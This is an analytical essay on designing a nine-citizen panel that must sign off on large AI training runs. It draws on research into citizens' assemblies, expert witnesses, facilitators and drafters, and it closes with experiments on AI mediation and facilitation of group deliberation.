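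Suppose the nine citizens split into three groups of three to share the reading, and one person in each group worries that thieves could steal the model. If each group reports only its majority view, no report mentions theft, even though a third of the panel shares the worry and two more refusals would block the run. A panel of nine is small enough to work without group reports.

### How much the panel must cover, and how quickly

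In 2020 Climate Assembly UK asked 108 citizens how the UK should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. Six parliamentary committees had commissioned it and told the organisers which topics to favour and which to drop if time ran short. Elstub, Carrick and colleagues surveyed and interviewed members and observed the sessions for *The Scope of Climate Assemblies* (2021), and concluded that the question was too broad for six weekends. British Columbia's assembly had spent about twice as many weekends on voting systems alone.

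The organisers tried to save time by splitting members into three topic groups, so only about 36 people voted on some recommendations. A civil servant told the researchers that it was hard to convince ministers that these recommendations carried weight. The groups also made decisions about travel and shopping without knowing what the others were deciding, although both affect the same emissions target.

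After the first weekend, about 77 percent of the members who answered felt they had influenced the decisions very much or quite a lot. After the third, when they had worked in separate groups, only 29 percent did. Agreement with the decisions fell much less, from 82 percent to 73 percent, and the difference between the average agreement scores was not statistically significant. The later decisions were also more detailed, so working in separate groups may not explain the whole drop in perceived influence. Still, most members agreed with decisions that fewer than a third felt they had influenced much. A keyholder panel could do the same, so a large majority of signatures would be weak evidence that the citizens were in control.

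Some of the options came from the assembly's expert leads, specialists the organisers had chosen to oversee the content. On the third weekend they presented ready-made "future scenarios" for a vote. One member couldn't see where the scenarios had come from and refused to take part in the first vote, explaining, "I didn't own what was being asked of me." Others asked why the assembly had not covered subjects such as freight transport. The lead facilitators often blamed these gaps on a lack of time. Time was short, but the committees had also put freight on their list of topics to drop.

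Elstub and colleagues propose setting the agenda in two steps. The commissioning body chooses a broad subject, and the members narrow it once they have learned the basics, which the researchers think they could do after one weekend. The researchers acknowledge that members might not narrow the subject enough, might spend a lot of time on it, or might stray into areas where the commissioning body won't act.

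The nine citizens could spend the first of their ten days on an overview and then choose a few issues to examine closely. The secretariat would write the overview, so it could still leave something out. A full list of the documents in the developer's 2,000 pages, with a one-line description of each, would make omissions easier to spot.

*Setting the agenda for climate assemblies* (2024) uses interviews with 14 specialists to compare narrow and broad agendas. The specialists believed that a narrow agenda gives citizens more time for each proposal and tends to produce advice that governments can use, while a broad one lets citizens challenge what the government takes for granted. The interviews did not test these effects. Practice varies widely. Finland's assembly appraised 14 proposals that the government had written, while members of a German assembly on nutrition chose their own sub-themes.

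The question of whether to sign must be narrow, because the chips require a definite answer. But if the panel votes only on individual applications, it will never consider whether anyone should be training models of that size. It would need a separate occasion for that, such as a yearly session with no applications to decide.

### Deadlines, urgency and silence

In the nine-member example, silence blocks the run. The opposite rule would start the run unless five members refused within ten days. Suppose two members are ill, four want to sign and three want to refuse. The run would be one signature short under the first rule, but it would start under the second because only three members refused. United States drug law uses both kinds of default. A company can usually begin a clinical trial 30 days after applying unless the regulator objects, but it can't sell the drug without approval.

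For training runs, refusal is the safer default, since a missed deadline is no evidence that a run is safe. Refusal also fits the hardware better, because the chips need signatures to proceed. Approval by default would require a person or an automatic system to supply the missing signatures at the deadline, and whoever controlled that mechanism would in effect hold a key.

The secretariat would have some power through delay whether the panel's silence meant approval or refusal. If silence meant approval, the secretariat could help a developer by sending the panel important pages on the ninth of its ten days. If silence meant refusal, the secretariat could stop a run by never finishing the file, since the ten days begin only when the panel receives it. The law could set a time limit for assembling the file and let the panel decide whether it was complete. The panel could also have the right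 to extend its own deadline once. If time still ran out, the application could lapse without counting as a judgment against the run, and the developer could apply again.

British Columbia's referendum shows how much a fallback rule can matter. STV won 57.3 percent of the vote and a majority in 77 of the 79 districts, but it needed 60 percent across the province, so the old voting system stayed. The assembly's staff had steered months of discussion but had no control over this threshold.

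A developer may say that every day of delay costs millions, or that a rival is about to overtake it. The panel would struggle to check either claim. The developer can also create urgency by applying late. According to Rose, Ontario's members felt rushed by deadlines and usually responded to contentious decisions by asking for more information. They voted three times on one technical rule about how to allocate seats. If keyholders hesitated in the same way, the default would take effect before they reached a decision.

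Some claims of urgency may be true, for example if a run would produce a model that defends against an attack already under way. The panel could require the developer to state in writing who would be harmed by waiting and how, and could disregard any harm that the developer could have avoided by applying sooner. If the claim still seemed plausible, the panel could sign for a small first stage and continue its review. This would reduce the delay and keep the panel's power to stop the run, but it would help only if the first stage was low in risk.

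### A fixed question and a right to change it

Parliament could stop the secretariat from choosing the wording by writing the question into law. The panel might always have to answer whether it authorises a particular run, up to a stated amount of compute and on stated conditions. The secretariat could then not put the burden on the doubters by asking whether there was "sufficient reason to delay" the run.

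But someone would still have to interpret the law. British Columbia's mandate fixed the subject, the form of the recommendation and the final date, but it left a gap about the number of seats, which the staff had to fill. A law on training runs would leave similar gaps, such as whether further training of an existing model counts as a new run. The secretariat could propose answers in writing, but the panel should be able to overrule them, or at least appeal to someone outside the secretariat.

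A right to amend the question would deal with options that the law had not foreseen. Any three members might be allowed to add an option to the ballot, with enough time to have it worked out in detail. Three members can't approve a run alone, but they could make the others consider an outside security test or a smaller run. The panel should still finish with a single vote on the whole run, to avoid the paradox in which every part passes although nobody supports the combination.

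Members might rarely use this right. Most of the people Lang interviewed did not want more control over procedure, because learning about voting systems was already hard enough. Keyholders with ten days would probably feel the same. The right would be easier to use if the chair had to ask for amendments at a fixed time on the second or third day. Irish assemblies have had a small group of members comment on meeting plans, proposed speakers and the time for each subject. Elstub and colleagues note that this is efficient but may undermine equality among members, a problem a panel of nine could avoid by letting everyone take part.

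### Who appoints and dismisses the secretariat

Ireland has used citizens' assemblies for more than a decade, and its politicians still play a large part in setting them up. According to the Citizens' Assembly's official website, parliament defines the terms of reference and the secretariat plans the work. Saintraint (2026), in *Gatekeepers or Guardians?*, explains that the prime minister appoints both the chair and the secretary. This fits poorly with guidance from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, which recommends a coordinating team at arm's length from the authority that commissions an assembly. Irish civil servants reply that the public already trusts them to run core institutions. They have also used their position to help members, for instance by negotiating payment for taking part.

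Control over an Irish assembly's agenda continues after the topic is chosen. Saintraint and Suiter's *Beyond Issue Selection* examines this control at several stages, using surveys in which members of assemblies between 2012 and 2023 reported how they thought others set and managed the agenda. A keyholder panel could run similar surveys after each decision. But members can report only on choices they know about, and they may never hear of an option that the secretariat dropped.

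Politicians were less involved in British Columbia. The government nominated the chair, but an all-party committee had to endorse him and approve the other senior staff. The premier reportedly told his party's legislators to stay away from the proceedings, and Lang found very little political interference. But the staff decided what members read, what they discussed and how many seats they could consider. Separate appointment can protect a secretariat from government interference, but it does little to limit the staff's influence over the citizens.

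An independent body to appoint the secretary would be worth having for training runs. Without one, a ministry that wanted a strong national AI industry could choose a secretary who shared that aim, or dismiss one whose panels kept refusing to approve runs. An appointing body that held no key and had no stake in the industry could give the secretary a fixed term and allow dismissal only for stated reasons.

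The panel's own part in dismissal is harder to design. In British Columbia, members could expel one another by a two-thirds vote, but they could not expel the chair. Letting nine citizens dismiss the secretary outright would go too far the other way, because a panel that had met the staff a week earlier would have little to compare them with and might judge them mainly on their manners. The British Columbia staff deliberately treated members as VIPs, and members gave them very high ratings. The staff may well have deserved those ratings, but newcomers notice courtesy much more easily than they notice that an option has been left out.

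The panel could instead have the right to file a complaint that the appointing body must investigate. To provide evidence, the secretariat could record every option it considered but left off the ballot, with its reasons. Former panel members, who would have seen how the staff handled other runs, could help review this record.

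## How expert witnesses shape a panel's view

Once the secretariat has settled the question, it has to find people who can help the panel answer it. According to Curato, Farrell and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence in Deliberative Mini-Publics*, members of mini-publics learn a good deal from one another, but much of what they learn comes from briefing papers and sessions with experts. In an Australian citizens' jury on an environmental issue, the significant change in members' preferences came after they received information and before they deliberated together. Other researchers have found that discussion mattered more.

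A panel member who changes their mind after hearing an expert may have learned something or may have deferred to the expert. Suppose a witness warns that the model would be easy to steal. A member who learned from the testimony can explain why, for example that the developer lets contractors copy the model's files, while one who deferred may remember only that the witness used to run security for a bank.

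### Finding people to testify

Organisers can't always get the witnesses they want. Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues (2020), in *Experts and evidence in deliberation*, studied three citizens' juries on wind farms in Scotland, held in 2013 and 2014. Each jury had 15 to 18 people, met over two Saturdays, and heard one supposedly neutral witness, two who favoured wind farms and two who opposed them. A stewarding board drew up the list of candidates. The organisers had to approach 25 people to recruit seven, including a member of the board, recruited because the organisers could find nobody else. They invited several women, but none could attend.

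People with a stake in the subject have more reason to agree to be witnesses. All the witnesses who favoured wind farms worked for a renewable energy company or a trade body. Roberts and colleagues suggest that this difference in motivation is partly why neutral witnesses are so hard to recruit. In Scotland, both the jurors and the other witnesses doubted the neutral witness's neutrality.

A keyholder panel would have the same trouble recruiting witnesses, but more often. At the Scottish acceptance rate, it would have to send about 18 invitations to get five witnesses for one run, or around 360 a year for 20 runs. The panel could offer fees, unlike the wind farm juries and the nine similar projects that Roberts and colleagues reviewed, and a real decision might attract people who would turn down a research exercise. But it would also need witnesses within days, and most people with first-hand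 experience of very large training runs have worked for the few companies that carry them out. The secretariat would probably rely on a short list of specialists who usually accept, and after a few runs it would know roughly what each of them would say.

The choice of witnesses can leave gaps, just as the choice of pages for the file can. If the secretariat invites three specialists in computer security and nobody who studies biological weapons, the citizens may learn a lot about theft and never ask whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

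Members may also have no way to find out how their expert witnesses were chosen. Roberts (2022), in *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini publics*, found no detailed and transparent account of how organisers of citizen deliberations on climate action had chosen their experts. A panel could easily fix this by having the file list everyone the secretariat approached, with the reasons and the replies. A member could then at least see, for example, if the only two critics on the list had declined.

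### Delivery and repetition

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 gives some idea of which testimony members act on. Its 99 citizens spent two weekends on climate change, heard 21 speakers and made 13 recommendations. *Climate change communication and public engagement in interpersonal deliberative settings* (Muradova, Walker and Colli, 2020) uses recordings of every talk to score the speakers on six principles from a communication handbook for climate scientists, such as speaking confidently, using real-life examples and telling a human story. It then counts how many of each speaker's proposals reached the final ballot.

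In Muradova and colleagues' simplest model, speakers did well if they communicated effectively and made many proposals, or if they made few proposals but other speakers repeated them. Muradova and colleagues conclude that effective communication was necessary for success but not sufficient. By their own results, though, it seems not to have been necessary, because the second group could do well without it.

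Repetition might help a proposal because members remember the proposal more easily, or because they take the repetition as a sign that it is sound. The repeated proposals may also have been prominent in Irish debate already. By Goldman's test, repetition may add little support for a claim if all the speakers took it from the same source, as five AI specialists might if they had all read the developer's safety report.

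A single good talk could also be enough to shape the panel's view. One speaker, who was there to share personal experience rather than expertise, talked only about food waste. Nobody else mentioned the subject, yet two of this speaker's four proposals reached the ballot. The members may have learned of a good idea that the experts had missed, or they may have responded to a simple message after hours of complicated ones.

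With only 21 speakers, the study can't separate these explanations, and good speakers may simply have had better proposals. But if delivery matters, it could distort a decision about a training run in either direction. It is easier for a witness to tell a story about a patient whom the new model might help than to explain why a safety test has a high error rate, and easier still to describe a man-made plague.

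### What members ask

Members can use questions to probe whether a witness has good reasons. In the Scottish juries, witnesses spoke for 10 to 15 minutes, took questions for about 20, and answered leftover questions by email before the second Saturday. The jurors seem to have been learning more than deferring, since Roberts and colleagues report that they mostly tried to expand their factual knowledge and clear up points they hadn't understood, and that they referred to the testimony later when they deliberated.

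The witnesses were less impressed. Four of the seven doubted that jurors could learn much in the time available, and several feared that a charismatic speaker would win them over. But the witnesses tended to consider their own evidence sound and their opponents' misleading, so their low opinion of the jurors is not very reliable. A more practical problem is that most of the witnesses said they would probably not do it again, while 97 percent of the jurors were willing to serve on another jury.

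Irish members questioned the climate experts too, but mainly for clarification. The experts answered from a podium, and the chair had introduced them as authorities who would explain the causes of climate change and the possible solutions. Together, the speakers proposed roughly 60 policies. Members occasionally suggested their own ideas, such as growing seaweed as an alternative to animal protein, but all 13 recommendations reflected the speakers' proposals. One member later recalled that the group had often asked the experts what to recommend because they felt like complete novices.

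That recollection describes deference quite directly. The match between proposals and recommendations is weaker evidence, because citizens who are new to a subject need other people to supply most of their options, and these members still had to choose among the 60. Even if they were following the experts, they were clearly not following the government, since they also recommended a tax on greenhouse gas emissions from farming, which the prime minister rejected as soon as the report came out.

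In a Dutch exercise in 2021, participants could not see or question the experts who informed them. More than 10,000 people used an online tool to compare ten climate policies that researchers and officials had selected. The tool showed whether each person's choices would cut emissions by 55 percent by 2030. It also presented each policy's effects as facts, for example, that offshore wind power creates jobs. Participants complained most often about the small number of options. But they could type in their own ideas, and some were more radical than anything on the list, such as giving nature legal rights.

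The Dutch exercise had about a hundred times as many participants as the Irish panel, so it was bound to collect more unusual ideas. The difference therefore doesn't show that the Irish members would have been more inventive without experts. The Dutch organisers also put only a sample of these ideas in their report and left them out of its main conclusions.

For the nine citizens, a risk estimate in the file could work like a statement in the Dutch tool. If the file gives the chance of serious harm as one in 10,000 without naming who is responsible for the figure, members can accept or reject it but can't find out how it was reached. The secretariat could be required to name the person responsible for every important estimate and make them available for questions.

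Experts influence what members talk about as well as what they recommend. For *Reactions to experts in deliberative democracy*, Müller, Kennedy and Maher (2023) transcribed more than 380,000 words spoken at the Irish assembly across all its subjects. They used statistical models to estimate how much of each agenda item, such as a testimony or question session, dealt with each topic. They found that topics experts raised tended to come up again in the discussion that followed, but didn't crowd out everything else.

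Some of this link between the experts' topics and the members' would exist even if the experts had no influence, because the agenda set the subject for both. A count of topics also can't show whether members agreed with the experts. If a witness spends an hour on the theft of AI models and the members then discuss theft for an hour, they may be disputing the testimony.

Müller and colleagues also found that members tended to react less strongly to testimony from women. Female experts may have differed from male ones in ways the statistical models didn't capture, but if the effect is real, members were responding partly to the speaker's gender. A keyholder panel could then give less attention to a security flaw because a woman had pointed it out. The secretariat should invite more women than the Scottish organisers managed to recruit, but that alone wouldn't make members listen to them as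 closely as they listen to men.

### A Finnish experiment on order and expertise

None of the evidence so far comes from an experiment, so it can't show what similar people would have thought after hearing different experts. *Expert hearings in mini-publics* (Leino and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that tested this in March 2021, when 70 Finns met online for a weekend to discuss their government's measures against COVID-19.

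The participants formed two groups of 35 that had no contact with each other. On Saturday, group A questioned a professor of public law and a sociologist, while group B questioned two health experts. On Sunday the groups swapped experts. Small groups of six to eight people wrote the questions, and each expert had about two minutes to answer each one. Afterwards the small groups discussed the answers. Everyone completed a survey when they signed up in February, another after Saturday's session and a third after Sunday's.

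Leino and colleagues expected the health experts to increase support for restrictions and the legal and social experts to reduce it. They also expected whichever pair came first to have the larger effect. One survey item asked whether containing the virus should depend on clear restrictions and orders instead of recommendations, on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree):

| | Group A | Group B |
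|---|---|---|
| Experts on Saturday | Legal and social | Health |
| Experts on Sunday | Health | Legal and social |
| Average in February | 3.91 | 3.43 |
| Change by Saturday evening | +0.11 | +0.46 |
| Change from Saturday to Sunday | +0.03 | −0.63 |
| Overall change | +0.14 | −0.17 |

Only group B's two daily changes were statistically significant. Its members moved toward stricter rules after hearing the health experts and moved back after hearing the other pair.

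Group B may have agreed with whoever had spoken last, but group A heard the health experts last and hardly moved, although it started with a higher average and so had less room to rise. Group B may also have learned something from each pair. Its members did better on factual questions at the end than in February, while group A, which had started with a higher score, barely improved. Chance could also explain part of the pattern. Both of group B's changes depend on Saturday's survey, so if the group's answers happened to be high that evening, the results would show a rise followed by a fall even if the experts had no effect.

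The other results gave the theory little support. Neither pair had a clear effect on responses to two further statements, about basic rights and protecting the health system. Leino and colleagues also combined attitudes to five actual restrictions, such as closing schools, into an index from 0 to 50. By Sunday evening, the index had risen by 2.7 points in group A and 2.4 in group B.

Much of that rise probably had nothing to do with the experts. The epidemic got worse between February and March, and 131 other people who answered a survey in March averaged 38.9, almost the same as the participants' final average. Leino and colleagues conclude that neither the experts' field nor the order of the hearings had a systematic effect.

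### What 70 people in one weekend can rule out

The experiment is good evidence against very large effects. If we treat the participants as independent, the published standard errors give a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −2.8 to +3.5 points for the effect of order on the index. So hearing one pair of experts first probably didn't change people's final support for restrictions by much more than three points out of 50. For the item in the table, the interval is about −0.3 to +0.9, so order could have had a substantial effect on that five-point scale. The true intervals are probably somewhat wider, because people in the same small group influence one another.

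A much smaller effect could decide a vote among nine people. Suppose each member has a 45 percent chance of signing if she hears one set of witnesses and a 55 percent chance if she hears another. If members vote independently, the chance of at least five signatures rises from 38 to 62 percent. An experiment with two groups of 35 would usually miss that ten-point difference, because its margin of error would be about 23 points either way.

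The Finnish results are also better evidence about the order of witnesses than about leaving some out, because both groups had heard all four experts by the end. Only Saturday's survey measured what people thought after hearing one side, and by then group B had moved toward stricter rules.

The participants had advantages that keyholders would lack. They had lived with COVID-19 restrictions for a year, so most presumably had opinions before they heard any expert. About 64 percent were highly educated, compared with 23 percent of Finns. They received no lectures or briefing papers, and the experts answered questions that the participants had written. Leino and colleagues think this format may explain why the experts had so little effect. Nine citizens who had never thought about training runs, and who started with 60 pages from the secretariat, might be easier to influence.

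Both groups also rated Sunday's experts more convincing than Saturday's, even though they heard different people on each day. Leino and colleagues suggest that the participants had become better at asking questions and the experts better at answering them. A panel might therefore recall its first witness at the end, when members would know better what to ask.

### When expert influence becomes excessive

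The Irish and Finnish findings seem to conflict, but a larger body of research suggests that both could be right. Newig's 2026 conference paper, *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens’ Assemblies?*, reviews 92 empirical studies of citizens' assemblies and other mini-publics. In the abstract, the only part that is public, Newig reports substantial evidence that experts influence what citizens discuss and recommend, but argues that whether this influence is excessive depends on the design of the process and its political setting.

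Newig lists five routes by which experts influence citizens:

- **Framing:** a witness could call the same training run a routine update or the largest run in history.
- **Deference to authority:** members accept a claim because of the witness's position.
- **Unequal information:** the witness knows things that members can't check.
- **Agenda-setting:** experts affect which subjects and options come up at all.
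- **Facilitators:** the people who run the discussion pass on the experts' views or decide how much attention they get.

Only the second of these is deference in the sense used here. Panel members who know less than the experts depend on them, and even a panel that distrusted every professor could be steered by how the issues were framed or what was on the agenda. Training members to be more critical of authority would therefore solve only part of the problem.

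These effects are strongest when time is short, the subject is highly technical, and the selection of experts lacks transparency or diversity. The panel in the example would clearly deal with a technical subject. Unless the rules changed, the selection of experts would also lack transparency, because the secretariat chooses the witnesses and doesn't have to explain its choices.

The panel's ten full days are more than twice the time the Irish assembly spent on climate change, and members who stay for several runs would learn as they go. But ten days may still be too few. Both members and experts in Ireland thought two weekends were far too few, and the keyholders would have to absorb much more technical material, without weeks between sessions to think or read.

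Newig reports that citizens consistently judge independently when they have plenty of time, hear competing experts, keep control over their own work and have neutral facilitators. The abstract doesn't show how much each condition contributes. A well-funded assembly is likely to have several of these conditions, which makes their effects hard to separate.

Giving members more time doesn't seem to be enough on its own. France's climate convention met for seven weekends, and experts still had a significant influence on its proposals. The UK's climate assembly met for six, and its members said little about the experts' information in their small-group discussions. If they were ignoring the evidence, they may have been more independent of the experts, but they also didn't learn from them.

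### Letting the panel choose its witnesses

If the secretariat's choice of witnesses is a problem, the panel could choose them itself. The Netherlands tried this in a national climate assembly that met between January and September 2025. As far as possible, members decided what information they wanted and which experts and stakeholders to invite.

In *The Experts the People Want*, Jacobs, Sipma and Praprotnik used a survey experiment to test whether letting assembly members choose their experts increased public trust in the experts' information. Half of the respondents read that the members had decided whom to hear, and the other half read only that experts had informed them. Public trust would matter to a keyholder panel whose decisions angered a powerful industry. But the experiment can't show whether members chose better witnesses than the organisers would have, or whether choosing made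 them less deferential.

Roberts and colleagues point out that people who are new to a subject may not know what they need to find out, so they can't tell who could help them. They may also pick witnesses who support what they already believe.

The Finnish participants give some reason for optimism about the first problem. They wrote sensible questions after watching only short videos about the experts, with one group asking whether statistics supported a curfew more than a mask requirement. But they fitted their questions to the experts they had been given, asking the legal and social experts about emergency powers and the health experts about vaccines and new variants. This isn't surprising, because the organisers had told them to stay within each expert's field, but it shows that members can control the questions and still have their thinking directed by the choice of witnesses.

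Consensus conferences in Denmark dealt with the difficulty by giving lay panels time to learn before they helped choose the experts. The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that assessed new technologies, began holding them in 1987. A panel of around 15 people typically spent two preparatory weekends learning about a subject and writing questions, then had a say in which experts would answer them. The experts testified in public, and the panel wrote its own report. Two preparatory weekends would take up four of the keyholders' ten days, but members who served for several runs would only need to learn the basics once.

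A set of Australian juries on nuclear power used a quicker compromise. The organisers chose the first day's witnesses, and jurors picked later ones from a list of people who had contributed to a public inquiry on the subject. Witnesses who couldn't attend could send a recorded or written statement.

The nine citizens could do something similar. An independent body, perhaps the one that appoints the secretary, could keep a public register of specialists who had agreed to be available at short notice. Each entry would list the specialist's employer, funding sources and past forecasts. The secretariat would choose two witnesses for the first two days, and members would choose the rest on the third day, including some who might argue opposite cases. Any three members could also call someone from outside the register. An outside specialist would still need access to the developer's data to say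 much about a particular run.

Members could also ask each witness to name a well-informed person who disagrees with them. This would help novices find critics they had never heard of. A witness might name a weak opponent, but that would be harder if several people had to answer the same question.

Members would still sometimes choose witnesses who shared their views. If the panel is divided, this may do little harm, because members who lean towards refusing will call critics of the run and the others will call its supporters. The bias is more worrying if all nine start out on the same side. The panel could guard against that by keeping one place for a witness who disagrees with the majority, even if no member asks for one.

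## How facilitators and drafters shape the decision

After the nine citizens have questioned their witnesses, they have to vote and give their reasons. The facilitator and whoever writes down the result can both affect what the panel decides.

### An hour with a facilitator

Suppose the panel spends an hour discussing whether thieves could steal the model. The facilitator picks the first speaker, who is worried about contractors, so the next few members talk about contractors too. Ten minutes in, the facilitator has to choose between two people who want to speak, one who has already spoken three times and one who hasn't spoken at all.

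A member says that contractors can copy the model's files, and the facilitator writes "some concern about contractors" on a flip chart. Anyone who checks the chart the next morning will find the weaker version. After 50 minutes, the facilitator asks whether everyone is broadly comfortable with the security. Two people nod, nobody objects, and the panel moves on. If the facilitator had asked who still had doubts, three members might have raised a hand.

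Someone has to stop the loudest member from taking over, keep notes and end the discussion, and whoever does this can shape the decision without bad intentions. Minority views dropped out of British Columbia's small-group reports in much the same way.

### What happens when the moderator takes sides

*Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013) describes a 2007 experiment in which 107 students in a Yale politics course voted on their own coursework, without knowing they were part of an experiment. They chose either three short papers or one short and one long, and then chose between two kinds of exam. The results bound the whole class. The students discussed each question for 15 minutes in groups of four to six, with a graduate student as moderator, and then voted by secret ballot.

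Spada and Vreeland randomly assigned the moderators' opinions. Neutral moderators introduced the choice and announced when time was up. Biased moderators also read out three short arguments for one option, at the start, halfway through and at the end. They could nod or shake their heads while students spoke but could do nothing else to persuade anyone, and they reported feeling paralysed by the script.

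The share of students who voted for the long paper rose from 17 percent with a neutral moderator to about 38 percent with one who favoured it. Only four of the 32 students in the groups whose moderator favoured the long paper had preferred it beforehand. In the exam vote, moderators who argued for the less popular option cut support for the popular one from 94 percent to about 74 percent. Arguing for the popular option had less effect, since almost everyone already supported it.

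The size of the effect is uncertain. For the long paper, the published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 37 percentage points, and allowing for the shared groups would probably widen it.

The experiment also can't separate the moderator's endorsement from the arguments that came with it. One argument was that students could use the short paper as a draft of the long one, which is a good reason to prefer that option. A student persuaded by it wasn't necessarily deferring to the moderator, although Spada and Vreeland say the class already had the information in the scripts.

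Undergraduates may be unusually willing to listen to graduate students. But the undergraduates understood their coursework far better than nine citizens would understand a training run, and research on persuasion suggests that motivated, well-informed people are harder to sway. Real moderators also have more freedom than scripted ones. One of the two researchers watched moderators of a budget council in Porto Alegre, Brazil, interrupt and shout at participants and warn them that critics of the city government would get no money for their projects.

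An effect as large as the one at Yale could easily decide a vote among nine people, and other research suggests that who leads a discussion matters outside universities too. Spada and Vreeland cite a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe, where differences between randomly assigned discussion leaders accounted for more than a third of the variation in outcomes. They also cite an experiment that compared active and passive moderators, all of whom kept their opinions to themselves, and found no robust difference in participants' policy views. Facilitators who share their opinions are therefore a bigger worry than those who only take an active role. Neither study isolated the effect of writing slanted notes on a flip chart or declaring agreement too early.

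### Who writes the reasons

A panel's reasons and conditions may matter as much as its vote, because the developer has to follow the conditions and later panels may rely on the reasons. *Opening-up or closing-down climate deliberations* (Demski, Cherry and colleagues, 2025) compares how two climate assemblies produced their texts. The comparison is based on the researchers' observations and isn't systematic, but some of its examples are easy to check.

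Climate Assembly UK's final report listed advantages and disadvantages that members saw in each policy. Several came almost word for word from the experts' slides. One slide read "air quality will also improve quickly", and the report attributed nearly the same sentence to members. They may well have agreed with it, but a reader can't tell whether they had weighed the claim or were repeating it from the screen, so the text is poor evidence of what they thought.

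The drafting also changed what the assembly recommended. Members ranked three complete scenarios for future travel, and the first two tied. The report merged them into a ban on new petrol, diesel and hybrid cars by 2030–2035 and a cut in car use of 2 to 5 percent per decade. The merged version became one of the assembly's best-known recommendations, although members had not voted on it.

A keyholder panel could run into the same problem. Suppose four members would sign if an outside team tested the developer's security, and four others would sign if the run were smaller. A drafter might record the condition as "an outside test or a smaller run". This looks like a compromise that all eight support, but the developer could choose the easier condition, and four of them would get nothing they had asked for.

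### Drafting in France

Members of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate had more control over their text. They started with their own ideas and revised them over several sessions. In the consumption group, 28 citizens suggested themes in the first session and drafted proposals in the second. By the third, facilitators had condensed the proposals into eight measures, which members rated for priority from 1 to 5. Members later dropped some measures, added others and brought one back in a new form. The working document kept the members' text separate from the experts' comments and the facilitators' notes.

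Even so, some decisions are hard to follow. Demski and colleagues write that the five highest-rated measures went to the full assembly. But in their table, regulating advertising survived with the lowest score of the eight measures, while three that scored higher were dropped. The table may contain an error, or someone may have made an exception, and a log of changes would show which.

The French members also had an unusual amount of help. President Macron had promised to pass on their measures "without filter" if they produced bills that were ready to implement. *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) describes the process this required. Between sessions, facilitators compiled the proposals, 19 technical advisers assessed them, and six legal experts rewrote them in legal language. Members began the next session with the reworked versions. They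 had the final say on whether the legal text went into their report.

Giraudet and colleagues, who were among 30 researchers observing the process, saw some advisers push for particular measures or discard others. Members sometimes complained, and facilitators sometimes stepped in. The measures on buildings strongly reflected expert views. Other measures, such as a lower speed limit on motorways, were fairly far from what most experts had suggested.

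They conclude that all this help did not take away the members' freedom to choose. The best evidence is that members refused things the organisers wanted. For example, prominent organisers encouraged members to put their measures to a referendum, but members voted against doing so for almost all of the measures. In a survey at the last drafting session, members were about five times as likely to say facilitators had clarified their intentions as to say facilitators had proposed measures they hadn't thought of. This evidence is somewhat weaker, since people don't always notice where an idea came from.

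The final votes were less impressive. Members learned the voting rules only a few hours beforehand. They voted on 44 blocks of measures, some with as many as 13 measures, so anyone who disliked one measure had to accept it or reject the whole block. They approved 43 of the blocks, nearly all with 85 percent or more in favor, although each member had worked on only about a fifth of the measures.

The lawyers' part is the most relevant to keyholders, because a condition on a training run has to be enforceable. Suppose the panel wants an outside team to test the developer's security before the run has used half its compute. A lawyer might turn this into a duty to "take reasonable steps to obtain independent assurance". The developer could meet that duty by hiring its own consultant after the run had finished. Members would notice the change only if they compared the two versions closely, perhaps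 on the evening of the tenth day.

### AI that drafts and mediates

Some of this work could go to language models, AI systems that read and write text. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers tested in 2024. Each participant writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model writes a set of possible group statements, for example 32. A second model predicts how each participant would rank them, and a ranked-choice voting rule combines the predictions to pick a winner. Participants vote on the leading statements and criticise the winner, and the system produces a revised set (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*).

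Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those written by human mediators. The machine also took seconds to write a statement, while the mediators took minutes. Groups were less divided afterwards. The machine's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to the number of people who held them, and its revised statements gave minority opinions somewhat more weight than that.

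Those are good results for a system meant to find common ground, but a keyholder panel often needs something else. Suppose seven members are satisfied with the developer's security and two have found a specific gap in it. All nine could endorse a statement that security is important and the developer should keep improving it. The text might omit the gap because it divides the group, even though it is what the other seven most need to hear about. The system selects statements for predicted approval, which doesn't show that they are accurate.

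AI can also help a group bring out facts that only one member knows. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some facts that the others lacked, and a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling them. An AI facilitator that couldn't see the facts summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early agreement. Without the facilitator, 15 of 46 groups unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 with it, whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

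This is fairly close to the situation of nine citizens who have divided up a long file. But the experiment counted a group as correct only if all three members agreed, and the AI made groups much more likely to agree, so some of the improvement may have come from persuading the last holdout rather than from better judgment. That would be harmless when the majority is right, but a panel wouldn't know whether it was. Córdova and colleagues also didn't compare the AI with trained human facilitators.

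A third experiment found less benefit and a clearer risk. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had groups of three spend five minutes discussing how to divide real donations among three charities. In the larger of their two studies, with 675 people, AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement. But one facilitator reduced the average share for a women's charity by 5.5 percentage points compared with groups without a facilitator. The transcripts suggest that the AI kept repeating the splits people proposed, including unusual ones, which made them seem more legitimate.

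Participants preferred having the AI and often said it made sure everyone was heard, but they shared turns no more evenly than they did without it. The researchers hadn't planned the analysis of individual charities in advance, and five minutes is very short. Still, a panel's satisfaction with its facilitator, human or AI, is weak evidence that the facilitator is neutral.

Summaries can also leave out some people's views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 written opinions and found that their summaries tended to under-represent minority positions and were affected by the order of the opinions. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that whether an AI summary of a debate included a speaker depended partly on when they had spoken. Summarising the debate in stages reduced that problem, but differences between parties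 remained. A summary could therefore omit a keyholder's doubt because of when they raised it, even if nobody intended that.

Nine members might also each bring their own AI assistant, but *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) suggests this could backfire. When AI agents made up a large share of a group, the group converged strongly, but on more abstract and less informative wording. People's usual resistance to AI-written phrases also weakened.

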